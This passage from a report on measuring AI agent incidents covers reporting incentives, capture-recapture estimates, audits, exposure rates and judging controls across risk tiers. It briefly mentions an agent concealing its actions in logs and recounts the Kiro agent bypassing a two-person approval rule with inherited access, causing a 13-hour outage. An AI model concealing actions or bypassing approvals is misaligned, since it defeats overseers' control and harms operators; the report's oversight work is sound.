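Rewarding low counts makes this worse. If the firm pays a bonus to the manager whose tier has the fewest events, the manager can earn it by making the agents safer or, much more easily, by discouraging reports. Whole companies face a similar temptation. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend reducing the burden of submitting reports and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

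### Protecting reporters without excusing harm

American aviation keeps reporting partly separate from punishment. Pilots, controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A federal rule bars their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from using those reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, although it can still find that the violation occurred. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of employees.

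Wei and Heim explain that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people report more freely when they don't expect a fine, but holding companies accountable requires the power to impose one. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial published alongside the study by Sari and colleagues, likewise argues that the value of a reporting system depends on its purpose. It also warns that people often overstate the similarities between aviation and health care, and the same caution applies to AI.

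Proposals for AI "safe harbours" differ in whom they would protect and from what. GovAI's pilots would cover companies that report early and frankly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favour safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went much further by proposing to limit developers' liability even for disasters, such as one causing 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly.

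The main objection is that protection weakens accountability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model law that would make developers strictly liable, so they could owe compensation even if they had taken care. It argues that this would push them to make models safe before release instead of after a major incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its comments on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, treats liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for developers' other duties.

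This is a strong objection to the Illinois bill, which would have protected developers from the consequences of harm in return for general safety documents and might not have produced any extra near-miss reports. The objection is weaker against protection that covers only the report. A regulator could agree not to penalise a company on the basis of a prompt near-miss report, yet still act on evidence it obtained elsewhere, and injured people could still sue. The protection could exclude severe incidents and deliberate concealment. The separation wouldn't be complete, because an investigator could still use a protected report to decide where to look, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for learning about near misses that would otherwise stay hidden.

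The firm can apply the same distinction to its employees. A manager shouldn't use someone's near-miss report in a performance review, but an employee who deliberately bypasses an approval step or hides an incident can still face discipline.

### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Even with good protection, the firm will miss events. It can estimate how many by comparing two sources that cover the same work.

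Suppose the middle tier completes 10,000 tasks in a quarter. A monitor finds 25 events, staff report 20, and 5 appear on both lists. The firm therefore knows of 25 + 20 − 5 = 40 distinct events.

Staff reported 5 of the monitor's 25 events, or 20%. If they also noticed 20% of all the events in the tier, their 20 reports represent a fifth of the total, which must therefore be 100. The general formula is:

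estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

Here that gives 25 × 20 ÷ 5 = 100, so the recorded share is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by marking some and seeing how many of those they catch the next time. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applies it to drug-induced kidney injuries in France and estimates that the national reporting database contained only 6.1% of them.

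The answer depends heavily on the overlap. With 4 shared events instead of 5, the estimate would be 125, and with 6 it would be 83. The simple formula also tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 at the end:

(26 × 21 ÷ 6) − 1 = 90

That raises the recorded share to 44%. But the usual 95% range for this estimate is about 40 to 140 events, so the recorded share could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. A full year of counts in the same proportions would narrow it to roughly 31% to 61%. The firm should therefore be cautious about claiming after a single quarter that one tier records a higher share of its events than another.

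The method also requires both sources to cover the same tasks. The firm must match their events correctly, which is easier if every record has a task number, and must remove false alarms first. In the study by Wetzels and colleagues, where coverage differed, the five methods found 68 events with no overlap, so the simple formula would require dividing by zero. Chapman's version would give an estimate of 587 from the doctors' 20 events and the 27 from a patient questionnaire. That estimate means little because the doctors were logging events among 4,095 patients, while only 91 patients filled in the questionnaire.

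### When both sources find the same easy cases

The most dangerous error arises when some events are easier to spot than others. Suppose the middle tier really has 100 events. In 30 of them the agent does something obvious, such as trying to delete a supplier. In the other 70 it makes a plausible mistake, such as entering an out-of-date address.

| | Actual events | Monitor finds | Staff report | On both lists |
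|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Plausible | 70 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

The monitor and the staff each find as many events as before, but both now find 10 of the same events. The formula gives 25 × 20 ÷ 10 = 50, which is half the true number. The firm has recorded 35 distinct events, so it would believe it had recorded 70% of all events when it had recorded only 35%. Employees who file reports because they have seen the monitor's alerts also increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate in the same way. OpenAI's result is an extreme case, because when one source contains everything in the other, the formula implies that the larger source has missed nothing.

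The estimate can also be too high if the sources specialise in different events. Pooling all the incidents in the study by Sari and colleagues gives an estimate of 303 × 54 ÷ 33, or about 496. But record review was much better at finding harmful incidents, and staff reported a higher fraction of the minor ones. Estimating the two groups separately gives 136 harmful and 297 minor incidents, or 433 in total.

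Splitting events by type or severity is therefore worth trying, but it can't fully correct the estimate in the table. The formula gives the right answer for the obvious events, 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The plausible events have no overlap, so the formula can't be used, and Chapman's version gives 35 instead of 70.

### Checking the estimate with a random audit

A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone having noticed the event. The firm could pick 1,000 of the quarter's 10,000 tasks at random and have reviewers read the logs without knowing which tasks already have a report. The sample should contain about 5 events if the estimate of 50 is right, and about 10 if the true total is 100. Finding 10 or more would be strong evidence against the lower figure, since that would happen only about one time in 40 if the total were 50.

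The audit also provides a separate estimate of the share of events that were recorded. In the first example, which had 40 recorded events, suppose the reviewers find 12 events in the 1,000 tasks and 4 of them are already in the records. That suggests that about a third of events were recorded and that the total is about 120. The two-source estimate of the recorded share was slightly higher, at 40%, but the audit is also imprecise with only 12 events, so the two results are compatible.

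The main obstacle is the time that review takes. At three minutes a task, 1,000 tasks would take 50 hours, and complicated tasks would take much longer. In Rutberg and colleagues' study, nurses had up to 20 minutes for each record. The firm could save time by copying the two-stage design that Sari and colleagues used. An AI model would screen all 1,000 logs, and people would check every task it flagged and a random 10% of the rest. If they found 2 events in that 10%, they would estimate that the screening had missed about 20.

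The reviewers need more than the agent's own account of its work. An out-of-date address looks normal in a log unless someone compares it with the supplier's current details, and a model that conceals its actions could leave a misleading record. Even a careful audit can therefore miss events, so its count is a minimum.

The firm should audit every tier, including the low tier, where employees often correct a draft without telling anyone. Audits and overlap checks can also expose a fall in reporting that looks like an improvement in safety. Suppose the middle tier's manager is offered a bonus for fewer events, and staff reports drop from 20 to 8 in the next quarter. The monitor still finds 25 events, and 2 appear on both lists. The recorded total has fallen from 40 to 31, but the estimated total is still 25 × 8 ÷ 2 = 100, so the agents are making as many mistakes as before. Linking the bonus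 to the share of estimated events that are recorded, as measured by people outside the manager's team, would give the manager a reason to encourage reports.

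## Turning counts into rates that can be compared

A count of recorded events depends on how much work the agents did, how often that work went wrong, and how many of the failures someone recorded. For any tier and period:

recorded events = exposure × true event rate × recorded share

The true event rate covers every event, noticed or not. Suppose the firm's middle tier completes 400,000 tasks in a quarter and 25 in every 100,000 produce an event, for a total of 100 events. If the firm records 40% of them, its log contains 40.

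In the next quarter the log contains 80. Any one of the three quantities could have doubled:

| What changed | Tasks | True events per 100,000 tasks | Recorded share | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400,000 | 25 | 40% | 40 |
| Growth in use | 800,000 | 25 | 40% | 80 |
| Higher risk | 400,000 | 50 | 40% | 80 |
| Better detection | 400,000 | 25 | 80% | 80 |

Growth in use means more harm for the firm to deal with, but its agents are as reliable as before. Higher risk means that the agents or their controls have got worse. Better detection is good news, because the number of events is the same and the firm knows about more of them. The causes can also combine. If tasks grew to 640,000 and the recorded share rose to 50%, the count would double without any change in risk.

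Agent use has been growing so fast that raw event counts can hide large changes in risk. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures use by OpenAI's own researchers at the prices outside customers would pay. If use doubled every month and events grew in step with it, the monthly count would be eight times as high after three months. It would still be four times as high if the agents had come to cause half as many events for the same amount of use.

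Changes in detection can also be large. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. At a firm with the same mix, the count would fall by more than a third if people stopped reporting and the monitors caught no more than before.

### The firm's three tiers

To compare its tiers, the firm can rearrange the equation:

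true event rate = recorded events ÷ (exposure × recorded share)

The table does this for a full quarter, on a larger scale than the earlier examples. The firm estimated the recorded shares from overlapping sources and random audits.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Recorded near misses | 30 | 28 | 19 |
| All recorded events | 40 | 40 | 20 |
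| Recorded events per 100,000 tasks | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Recorded share | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Estimated events | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| Estimated events per 100,000 tasks | 20 | 25 | 125 |

The raw counts make the high tier look the safest, with half as many events as either of the others. Dividing by the number of tasks makes it look 50 times as risky as the low tier. Much of that gap exists because the firm records eight times as large a share of events in the high tier as in the low tier. After correcting for this, the high tier's rate is about 6 times the low tier's. The low tier still has the most events in total, an estimated 400 out of 525, because it handles far more tasks.

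The corrected rates are only as accurate as the recorded shares, and the smallest share matters most. If the firm records 5% of the low tier's events instead of 10%, that tier's rate is 40 per 100,000 tasks and the gap shrinks to about 3 times. At a share of 1.6%, the gap disappears. The middle tier's 40% share is also uncertain. The earlier overlap example gave a range of 29% to 100%, which would put that tier's rate between 10 and 34 per 100,000 tasks, so the firm can't tell whether it is higher or lower than the low tier's 20.

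The calculation also assumes that the firm records incidents and near misses equally well within each tier. This may be wrong in the low tier, where customers complain about overpayments but employees correct drafts without reporting them. Suppose the firm records 50% of the low tier's incidents and 8% of its near misses. The estimated total is then 10 ÷ 0.5 + 30 ÷ 0.08 = 395, almost the same as before. But only 20 of those events are incidents, whereas applying a 10% share to both types gives 100. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, since the hospital staff studied by Sari and colleagues reported a smaller share of harmful incidents than of minor ones. If an audit is large enough, the firm should estimate the two shares separately.

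### Choosing a unit of exposure

The firm could have measured exposure in tool calls instead of tasks. A tool call is a single step in which an agent uses software, for example to search a database or send a message. Suppose a low-tier draft takes 2 calls, a middle-tier edit takes 10, and a high-tier request takes 100 because the agent has to check the customer's contract, payments and past complaints. If each event comes from one faulty call, the ranking reverses:

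| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Estimated events per 100,000 tasks | 20 | 25 | 125 |
| Estimated events per 100,000 tool calls | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Both rankings are correct, because high-tier agents are the least likely to go wrong at any one step but take so many steps that their tasks are the most likely to go wrong. The firm hands over whole tasks, so rates per task are better for deciding what work to give to agents, while rates per tool call are more useful for deciding whether to check individual actions. A reviewer who used tool calls without adjusting for the recorded share would find exactly one recorded event per 100,000 calls in every tier, and might conclude that the tiers were equally risky.

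Several measurements published in 2026 could help a firm choose a unit, and they also show how much activity a single unit can contain.

Incidents per session may not be comparable across tiers, because sessions differ in how much the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session has about four turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and the agent's work on it. A prompt sets off around 10 actions on average, so a session contains roughly 40. But a novice's prompt typically sets off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12, and some prompts set off more than 100. A tier with more expert users will therefore have more activity per session, and more chances for something to go wrong. The figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is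 a substantial share of the total. A firm would need to include such use, since agents that run without a user present may be the ones that worry it most.

**Tasks.** A rate per task is easy to explain to managers, but the size of tasks can change. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise, over the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. If a tier's tasks double in length and its agents stay as reliable at each step, its events per task will roughly double. The firm can account for this by comparing tasks of similar length.

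**Tool calls.** Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Anthropic chose this unit because it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into a session. It warns that the sample overrepresents work with many steps in a row, such as repeated edits to files. A firm that runs its own agents can label every call with a task number and calculate rates per call and per task. It would have to count events separately for each rate, because repeated attempts within a task could count as one event in the per-task rate but several in the per-call rate.

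**Irreversible actions.** Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A rate based on these calls would better reflect the potential for serious harm than one that includes every file an agent opens. But Claude classified the calls from the context it could see, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The firm can classify its own calls more reliably. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which analyzes 177,000 agent tools, explains that an agent's tools define the actions it can take. The firm could therefore list the tools that close accounts or release payments and count each use. It should then divide only the number of events that came from those actions by the number of uses. This unit wouldn't work for the low tier, where an employee sends every letter and the agents take no irreversible actions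 themselves.

**Agent-hours.** *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday for OpenAI's research teams in the same month. Agent-hours depend heavily on how a firm counts idle time. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of session delays come from waiting for human input.

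Counting waiting time would probably lower the high tier's event rate the most, because those agents have to wait for approval. An agent that waits for 60% of the day would have an event rate 60% lower than if the firm counted only its working time. Faster output would raise the hourly rate, because the same work and mistakes would fit into fewer hours. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster. The firm also has to add up hours across agents that run at the same time. More than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues.

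Sometimes nobody can measure exposure directly, as with deepfakes, which anonymous users make with freely available software. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used the number of stars, or bookmarks, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every two years. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but after adjustment for stars and media attention, the rise began in March 2022. Stars reflect interest in a tool rather than the number of deepfakes people make with it, so the earlier date is much less certain than the change in the raw count.

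### How much chance could explain

Chance can also produce large differences between tiers when the counts are small. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, their number in each quarter follows a Poisson distribution. For a tier that averages λ events a quarter, the chance of getting exactly k is:

e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

A tier's event count typically varies by about the square root of its average. A tier that averages 100 events will often record about 10 more or fewer (10%), while one that averages 4 will often record about 2 more or fewer (50%).

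A 95% Poisson interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. To find it for the high tier's single incident, the firm looks for two averages. If the tier averaged only 0.025 incidents a quarter, the chance of one or more would be 2.5%. If it averaged 5.57, the chance of one or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing both averages by 20,000 tasks gives the interval in the last column:

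| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Incidents per 100,000 tasks | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 0.92 | 1.55 to 5.24 | 0.13 to 27.9 |

The high tier has the highest recorded incident rate, but its interval contains both of the others. Even if its true rate matched the low tier's 0.5, it would have about a 10% chance of recording at least one incident in 20,000 tasks. At the middle tier's rate of 3, the chance would be about 45%. The firm therefore can't tell whether high-tier tasks lead to incidents more or less often than tasks in the other tiers.

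The single incident proves that a harmful action can get past the approver, and an investigation may reveal how. Having only one in the quarter also makes a rate above 28 per 100,000 tasks, or about one in 3,600, unlikely. A quarter without any incidents would have been only a little more reassuring, since rates up to about 18 per 100,000 would still have been plausible. At one incident a quarter, the firm would need four years to collect 16, and the interval would still run from about 40% below the estimate to 60% above it.

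Including near misses gives the high tier 20 events, a rate of 100 per 100,000 tasks, with a much narrower interval of 61 to 154. The low tier's rate for all recorded events is 2 per 100,000 tasks, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.7. Chance can't explain the difference between the two rates, but differences in recording explain much of it.

The middle tier's recorded incident rate is 3 per 100,000 tasks, six times the low tier's 0.5, and the intervals don't overlap. Differences in recording could explain this too. If the recorded shares of 10% for the low tier and 40% for the middle tier apply to incidents, the estimated rates are 5 and 7.5 per 100,000 tasks, with intervals of 2.4 to 9.2 and 3.9 to 13.1. These intervals overlap heavily, even before the firm allows for errors in the shares.

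The intervals are also too narrow if events come in clusters. One faulty instruction could make an agent enter the wrong bank details for several suppliers on the same day. If only four such independent faults caused the middle tier's 12 incidents, chance could have changed the count by much more than the table's intervals show.

One way to check whether monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution is to compare their variance with their average, which should be about equal. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by the month in which they happened, the variance was 1.2 times the average, close enough for a Poisson model to fit well. Their deepfake incidents were more clustered, with a comparable ratio of 1.85 after allowing for trends. A common correction is to multiply the interval's width by the square root of the ratio, which would widen it by about 10% for the self-driving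 incidents and 36% for the deepfakes.

### Comparing media reports with mandatory reports

California's rules for self-driving cars provide an unusually good test of whether raw counts can be used in place of rates. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. The share of collisions that is recorded should therefore be high and fairly stable. By contrast, incidents usually enter the AI Incident Database because the media covered them, so the share it captures depends on what journalists and volunteers notice.

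Abraham and colleagues compared the two records from January 2019 to February 2025. They say the records overlap for 85 months, but those dates span only 74. The database had at most 4 self-driving incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions to the state in a single month.

The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the strongest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

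They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the records achieved:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.062 is close to none. The method made agreement harder because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the state's record never entered. The phases matched in about 13 of the remaining 39 months, or a third. That is better than the overall figure suggests, but still too poor to infer the state's record from the database.

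The state record and the database moved in opposite directions after the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, when one of its cars had reportedly dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, average monthly incidents were higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge in media coverage. It wasn't statistically significant, but a reviewer who relied on the database would have had no sign that taking the cars off the road had reduced collisions.

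The firm could make the same mistake with its own tiers, because its low-tier log is more like the media-based database and its high-tier log is more like California's collision records.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the autonomous miles driven in California, using mileage data available from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The raw monthly count was essentially flat during this period, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents.

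The count stayed flat as the cars' mileage grew, so the rate fell, but the decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, a slope at least that steep in either direction would appear about 27% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with either falling risk or no change.

The exposure figure doesn't match the incidents well either. The miles were driven only in California, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions. One incident is an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which isn't an event on the road. Abraham and colleagues note that the average rate is comparable to human drivers' rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but they urge caution because the database also includes near misses and minor events that nobody would report to the police. The rate is also uncertain because of chance,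 with a 95% Poisson interval for 39 incidents of 1.2 to 2.3 per million miles. A more reliable rate would divide the collisions that companies reported to California by the miles they drove there, so that both figures covered the same cars on the same roads.

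## Judging from the differences between tiers whether controls fit

After correction for uneven recording, the firm's high tier has about six times the event rate of its low tier, but that alone doesn't show that either tier has the wrong controls. High-tier tasks may be harder, and the approver may already stop nearly every mistake before it does harm. No published study appears to have tested whether differences between tiers reliably identify ill-fitting controls in AI deployments, so a reviewer has to rule out other explanations case by case. Five patterns are particularly easy to misread.

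### Many incidents in a low tier

The firm recorded 10 incidents in its low tier and only one in its high tier, but the low tier handles 100 times as many tasks, and its incidents usually do little harm. The higher count alone therefore doesn't show that the low tier needs stricter controls. The low tier might also contain a few risky uses that belong in a higher tier.

Splitting the incidents by task type helps to separate these explanations. Suppose 8 of the 10 came from letters that quote fees, and such letters make up 100,000 of the tier's 2 million tasks. Fee letters would then have 8 recorded incidents per 100,000 tasks, compared with about 0.1 per 100,000 for all other tasks. The controls would be adequate for most drafts but too weak for fee letters. If the firm added a check to every draft, 95% of the checks would go to tasks that cause a fifth of the incidents.

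If incidents occurred at a similar rate in every type of task, moving a few uses to another tier wouldn't help. The firm would then have to weigh the cost of a tier-wide control against the harm it could prevent.

### Crash reports for two levels of automation

Differences in recording can also make one tier look worse than another, as US crash reports show. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, collects reports on two groups of vehicles that resemble tiers. The first group has driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road throughout. The second has automated driving, which is meant to do all the driving under set conditions without a driver's involvement.

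Raw report counts are unsuitable for comparing automated driving with driver assistance because companies must report more kinds of crashes for automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. About 2,615 of the automated driving reports concern less serious crashes that companies don't have to report for driver assistance. Without them, automated driving has about 2,810 reports, fewer than driver assistance. Even then the rules differ slightly, because a crash in which a vehicle needs towing counts as serious only for automated driving. NHTSA applies the stricter rule because automated driving systems have more control over the car, which is a sensible reason for closer oversight.

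The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar problem when it compared highly automated vehicles with human drivers. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the records it examined, for example because a person was driving. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records.

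Crash recording also varies among driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers the first 392 crashes, of which Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*. Some makers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. CarExpert reports that 258 of the crashes came to light through automatic data and 139 through complaints or claims, with some overlap. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

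The reports don't include mileage either. Anderson reports in *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* that Tesla's total for May 2026 was 207, its highest for any month. More driving could explain that record as easily as more dangerous driving. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage, but NHTSA declined because it uses the reports to find possible defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also declined to require near-miss reports, citing the extra burden.

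NHTSA has nevertheless used crash reports to show that a control was too weak. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, using video and vehicle data where they could. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, they estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents in which they could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

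These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little, and Tesla issued a recall in December 2023. Automatic data collection didn't fully explain why Tesla's crash reports differed from those of other makers, but NHTSA didn't rely on the counts alone. The firm can likewise check whether the control had a realistic chance to prevent each of its own incidents.

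### Many near misses but few incidents in a high tier

The firm's high tier has 19 recorded near misses and one incident. One manager might conclude that the approval step works so well that every tier should have it, and another that one incident a quarter is too few to justify the approver's time.

The caught share is near misses divided by all events. It is a rough measure of how often something stops an event before it causes harm. The last row of the table shows how uneven recording could change this share.

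| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded near misses | 30 | 28 | 19 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Caught share | 75% | 70% | 95% |
| Caught share after the example correction | 95% | 70% | 80% |

If the firm records 50% of incidents but only 8% of near misses in the low tier, as assumed earlier, the corrected caught share is 95%. In the high tier, the approval system logs every refusal, but the firm may not learn of a wrong approval unless a customer complains. If it records 95% of near misses and 20% of incidents, the tier has 20 near misses and 5 incidents, or a caught share of 80%. The middle tier stays at 70% if the firm records both types equally well. The low tier, which looked much worse than the high tier before the correction, now looks better.

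Chance matters too, since 19 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run caught share from 75% to almost 100%. The caught share also includes events that only luck stopped. If luck stopped 4 of the 19 near misses, the approver stopped 15 of the 20 recorded events.

Adding a second control can make the tier much safer with little effect on the caught share. If all 40 of the middle tier's events were wrong changes to suppliers' bank details, the validation check stopped 28 and the other 12 led to incidents. If the finance team now phones suppliers and catches 9 of those 12, only 3 incidents remain. The 28 changes that the validation check stops no longer count as near misses, because the phone call could still have caught them. The caught share therefore rises only from 70% to 75% (9 ÷ 12), although incidents fall by three quarters.

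To check whether the approver is effective, the firm can audit a random sample of approved actions for unnoticed harm and record what stopped each near miss. It can also plant harmful requests in a test system and count how many the approver refuses.

Public records are a poor basis for judging whether controls fit. The registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues has 25 records in which a generative AI agent acted under an approval step. Of these, 23 came from researchers who disclosed a flaw or demonstrated an attack, and none of those involved harm. The other two came from actual use, and both caused harm. The low overall share of harm is therefore weak evidence that approval works. Kumar and colleagues also note that people seldom report controls that hold, so public records would probably understate the share of problems that controls catch.

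The approver helped keep the incident count low, so the low count isn't evidence that the approval step is unnecessary. If the approver stopped all 19 near misses and nothing else would have caught them, the tier would have had 20 recorded incidents without that step. A tier with a pointless control can also have few incidents, but that control would have few harmful actions to stop.

### No events in a high tier

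A quarter with no events in the high tier would be even easier to misread. The tasks might be safe, or access limits might prevent the agents from attempting anything dangerous. The tier might also have had too little activity for an event to be likely, or its recording system might have failed. Abraham and colleagues call the corresponding phase in their scheme "No Evidenced Occurrence" and do not treat it as evidence that nothing happened.

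A quarter with no near misses can be stronger evidence that something has changed than a quarter with no incidents. If the high tier averages one incident a quarter, it will have none in about 37% of quarters by chance. If it averages 19 near misses a quarter, the chance of recording none is less than one in 100 million, assuming they occur independently. A sudden drop to zero therefore means that something has changed, and the firm should check the logging before concluding that the agents have improved. It could plant ten harmless test events and count how many reach the records.

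A clean record is more reassuring when it covers more tasks. To be reasonably confident that the incident rate is below 1 per 100,000 tasks, the firm would need about 370,000 tasks without an incident. At 20,000 tasks a quarter, that would take more than four and a half years, and the firm would probably change its models several times in that period.

If the recording works, logs of blocked attempts can help explain the lack of events. Many attempts to use forbidden tools would suggest that the access limits are useful. If there were no attempts, that would be better evidence that the limits are unnecessary, but an agent might avoid a tool only because it knows the tool is unavailable.

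### Events bunched at the border between tiers

Suppose the firm treats customer credits of up to $100 as edits to internal records, which belong in the middle tier. Larger credits go to the high tier and need approval. The firm then finds that 8 of the middle tier's 40 recorded events involve credits between $90 and $100. It could lower the limit to $90, but first it needs to know how many tasks fall in that range.

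If these credits make up 20% of the middle tier's tasks, the firm should expect them to account for 20% of its events. If they make up only 2%, or 8,000 tasks, their recorded event rate is 100 per 100,000, ten times the tier's average. That would be a good reason to suspect the limit is in the wrong place.

Another possible cause is that employees are avoiding the approval step. An employee who doesn't want to wait might ask for two credits of $95 instead of one of $190. Lowering the limit would then just encourage people to split their requests into smaller credits. The firm can look for repeated credits to one customer on the same day, and compare the number of credits just below the limit with the number just above it. A sharp drop at exactly $100 that began when the firm introduced the limit would point to avoidance.

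Events may also cluster near the border between two tiers because people or software assign the wrong tier. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had language models classify news reports of AI incidents by the EU AI Act's four risk levels. The best result matched expert labels only 54% of the time, although the same model was right 94% of the time about whether an incident happened before or after deployment. Newer models with access to a firm's own logs may do better. A firm can measure the error by having someone assign tiers to a sample of events near the border without seeing the original labels.

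Some tier schemes put almost everything near a border. Under the framework from Liu and colleagues, one more point on a single property can move an agent from tier 2 to tier 3. Knowing that an event involved an agent near the border therefore adds little. Grouping events by the property that determined the tier, such as access to sensitive data or irreversible actions, would be more useful.

### One cause in every tier

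When the same cause appears in all three tiers, the firm may be able to fix it instead of tightening every control. Suppose an outdated fee table contributed to 9 recorded events in the low tier, 10 in the middle tier and 6 in the high tier. It put wrong fees in letters, wrong charges in internal records and wrong amounts in proposed refunds. Correcting the table would remove the cause of a quarter of the firm's 100 recorded events without adding approvals.

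Dates and version numbers help identify a shared source of errors. If the errors began in every tier on the day the firm changed the table, the table is the likely cause. If they began at different times and involved different data, the similarity between tiers may be only superficial.

Broad categories can make incidents in different tiers look similar. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. They developed the categories from the whole collection, and broad ones, such as an agent exceeding its boundaries, could cover very different events. Finding a broad category in every tier is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

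Wang and colleagues also found that the same kind of failure takes different forms as autonomy rises. At high autonomy, some incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and some were impossible to undo. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a two-person approval rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A firm that has problems with inherited permissions in every tier could fix them once for all agents, but still require stronger safeguards wherever an agent could cause an outage.

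### Evidence that a control is too heavy

Event counts can suggest that a control is too weak, but to show that it is too heavy, a firm needs separate evidence of the resources it uses or the work it obstructs. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, but that regulators lack a method for deciding when requiring an AI evaluation is proportionate. A firm can at least measure four signs that its own controls are too heavy.

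| Sign | What to measure | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks blocked | Refused requests that independent reviewers would approve | The original request lacked necessary information |
| Approvals given without reading | Reading times, and the share of planted harmful requests refused | Some familiar requests take only seconds to judge |
| Delays | Time from request to decision, and how often a customer is waiting | The firm has too few approvers |
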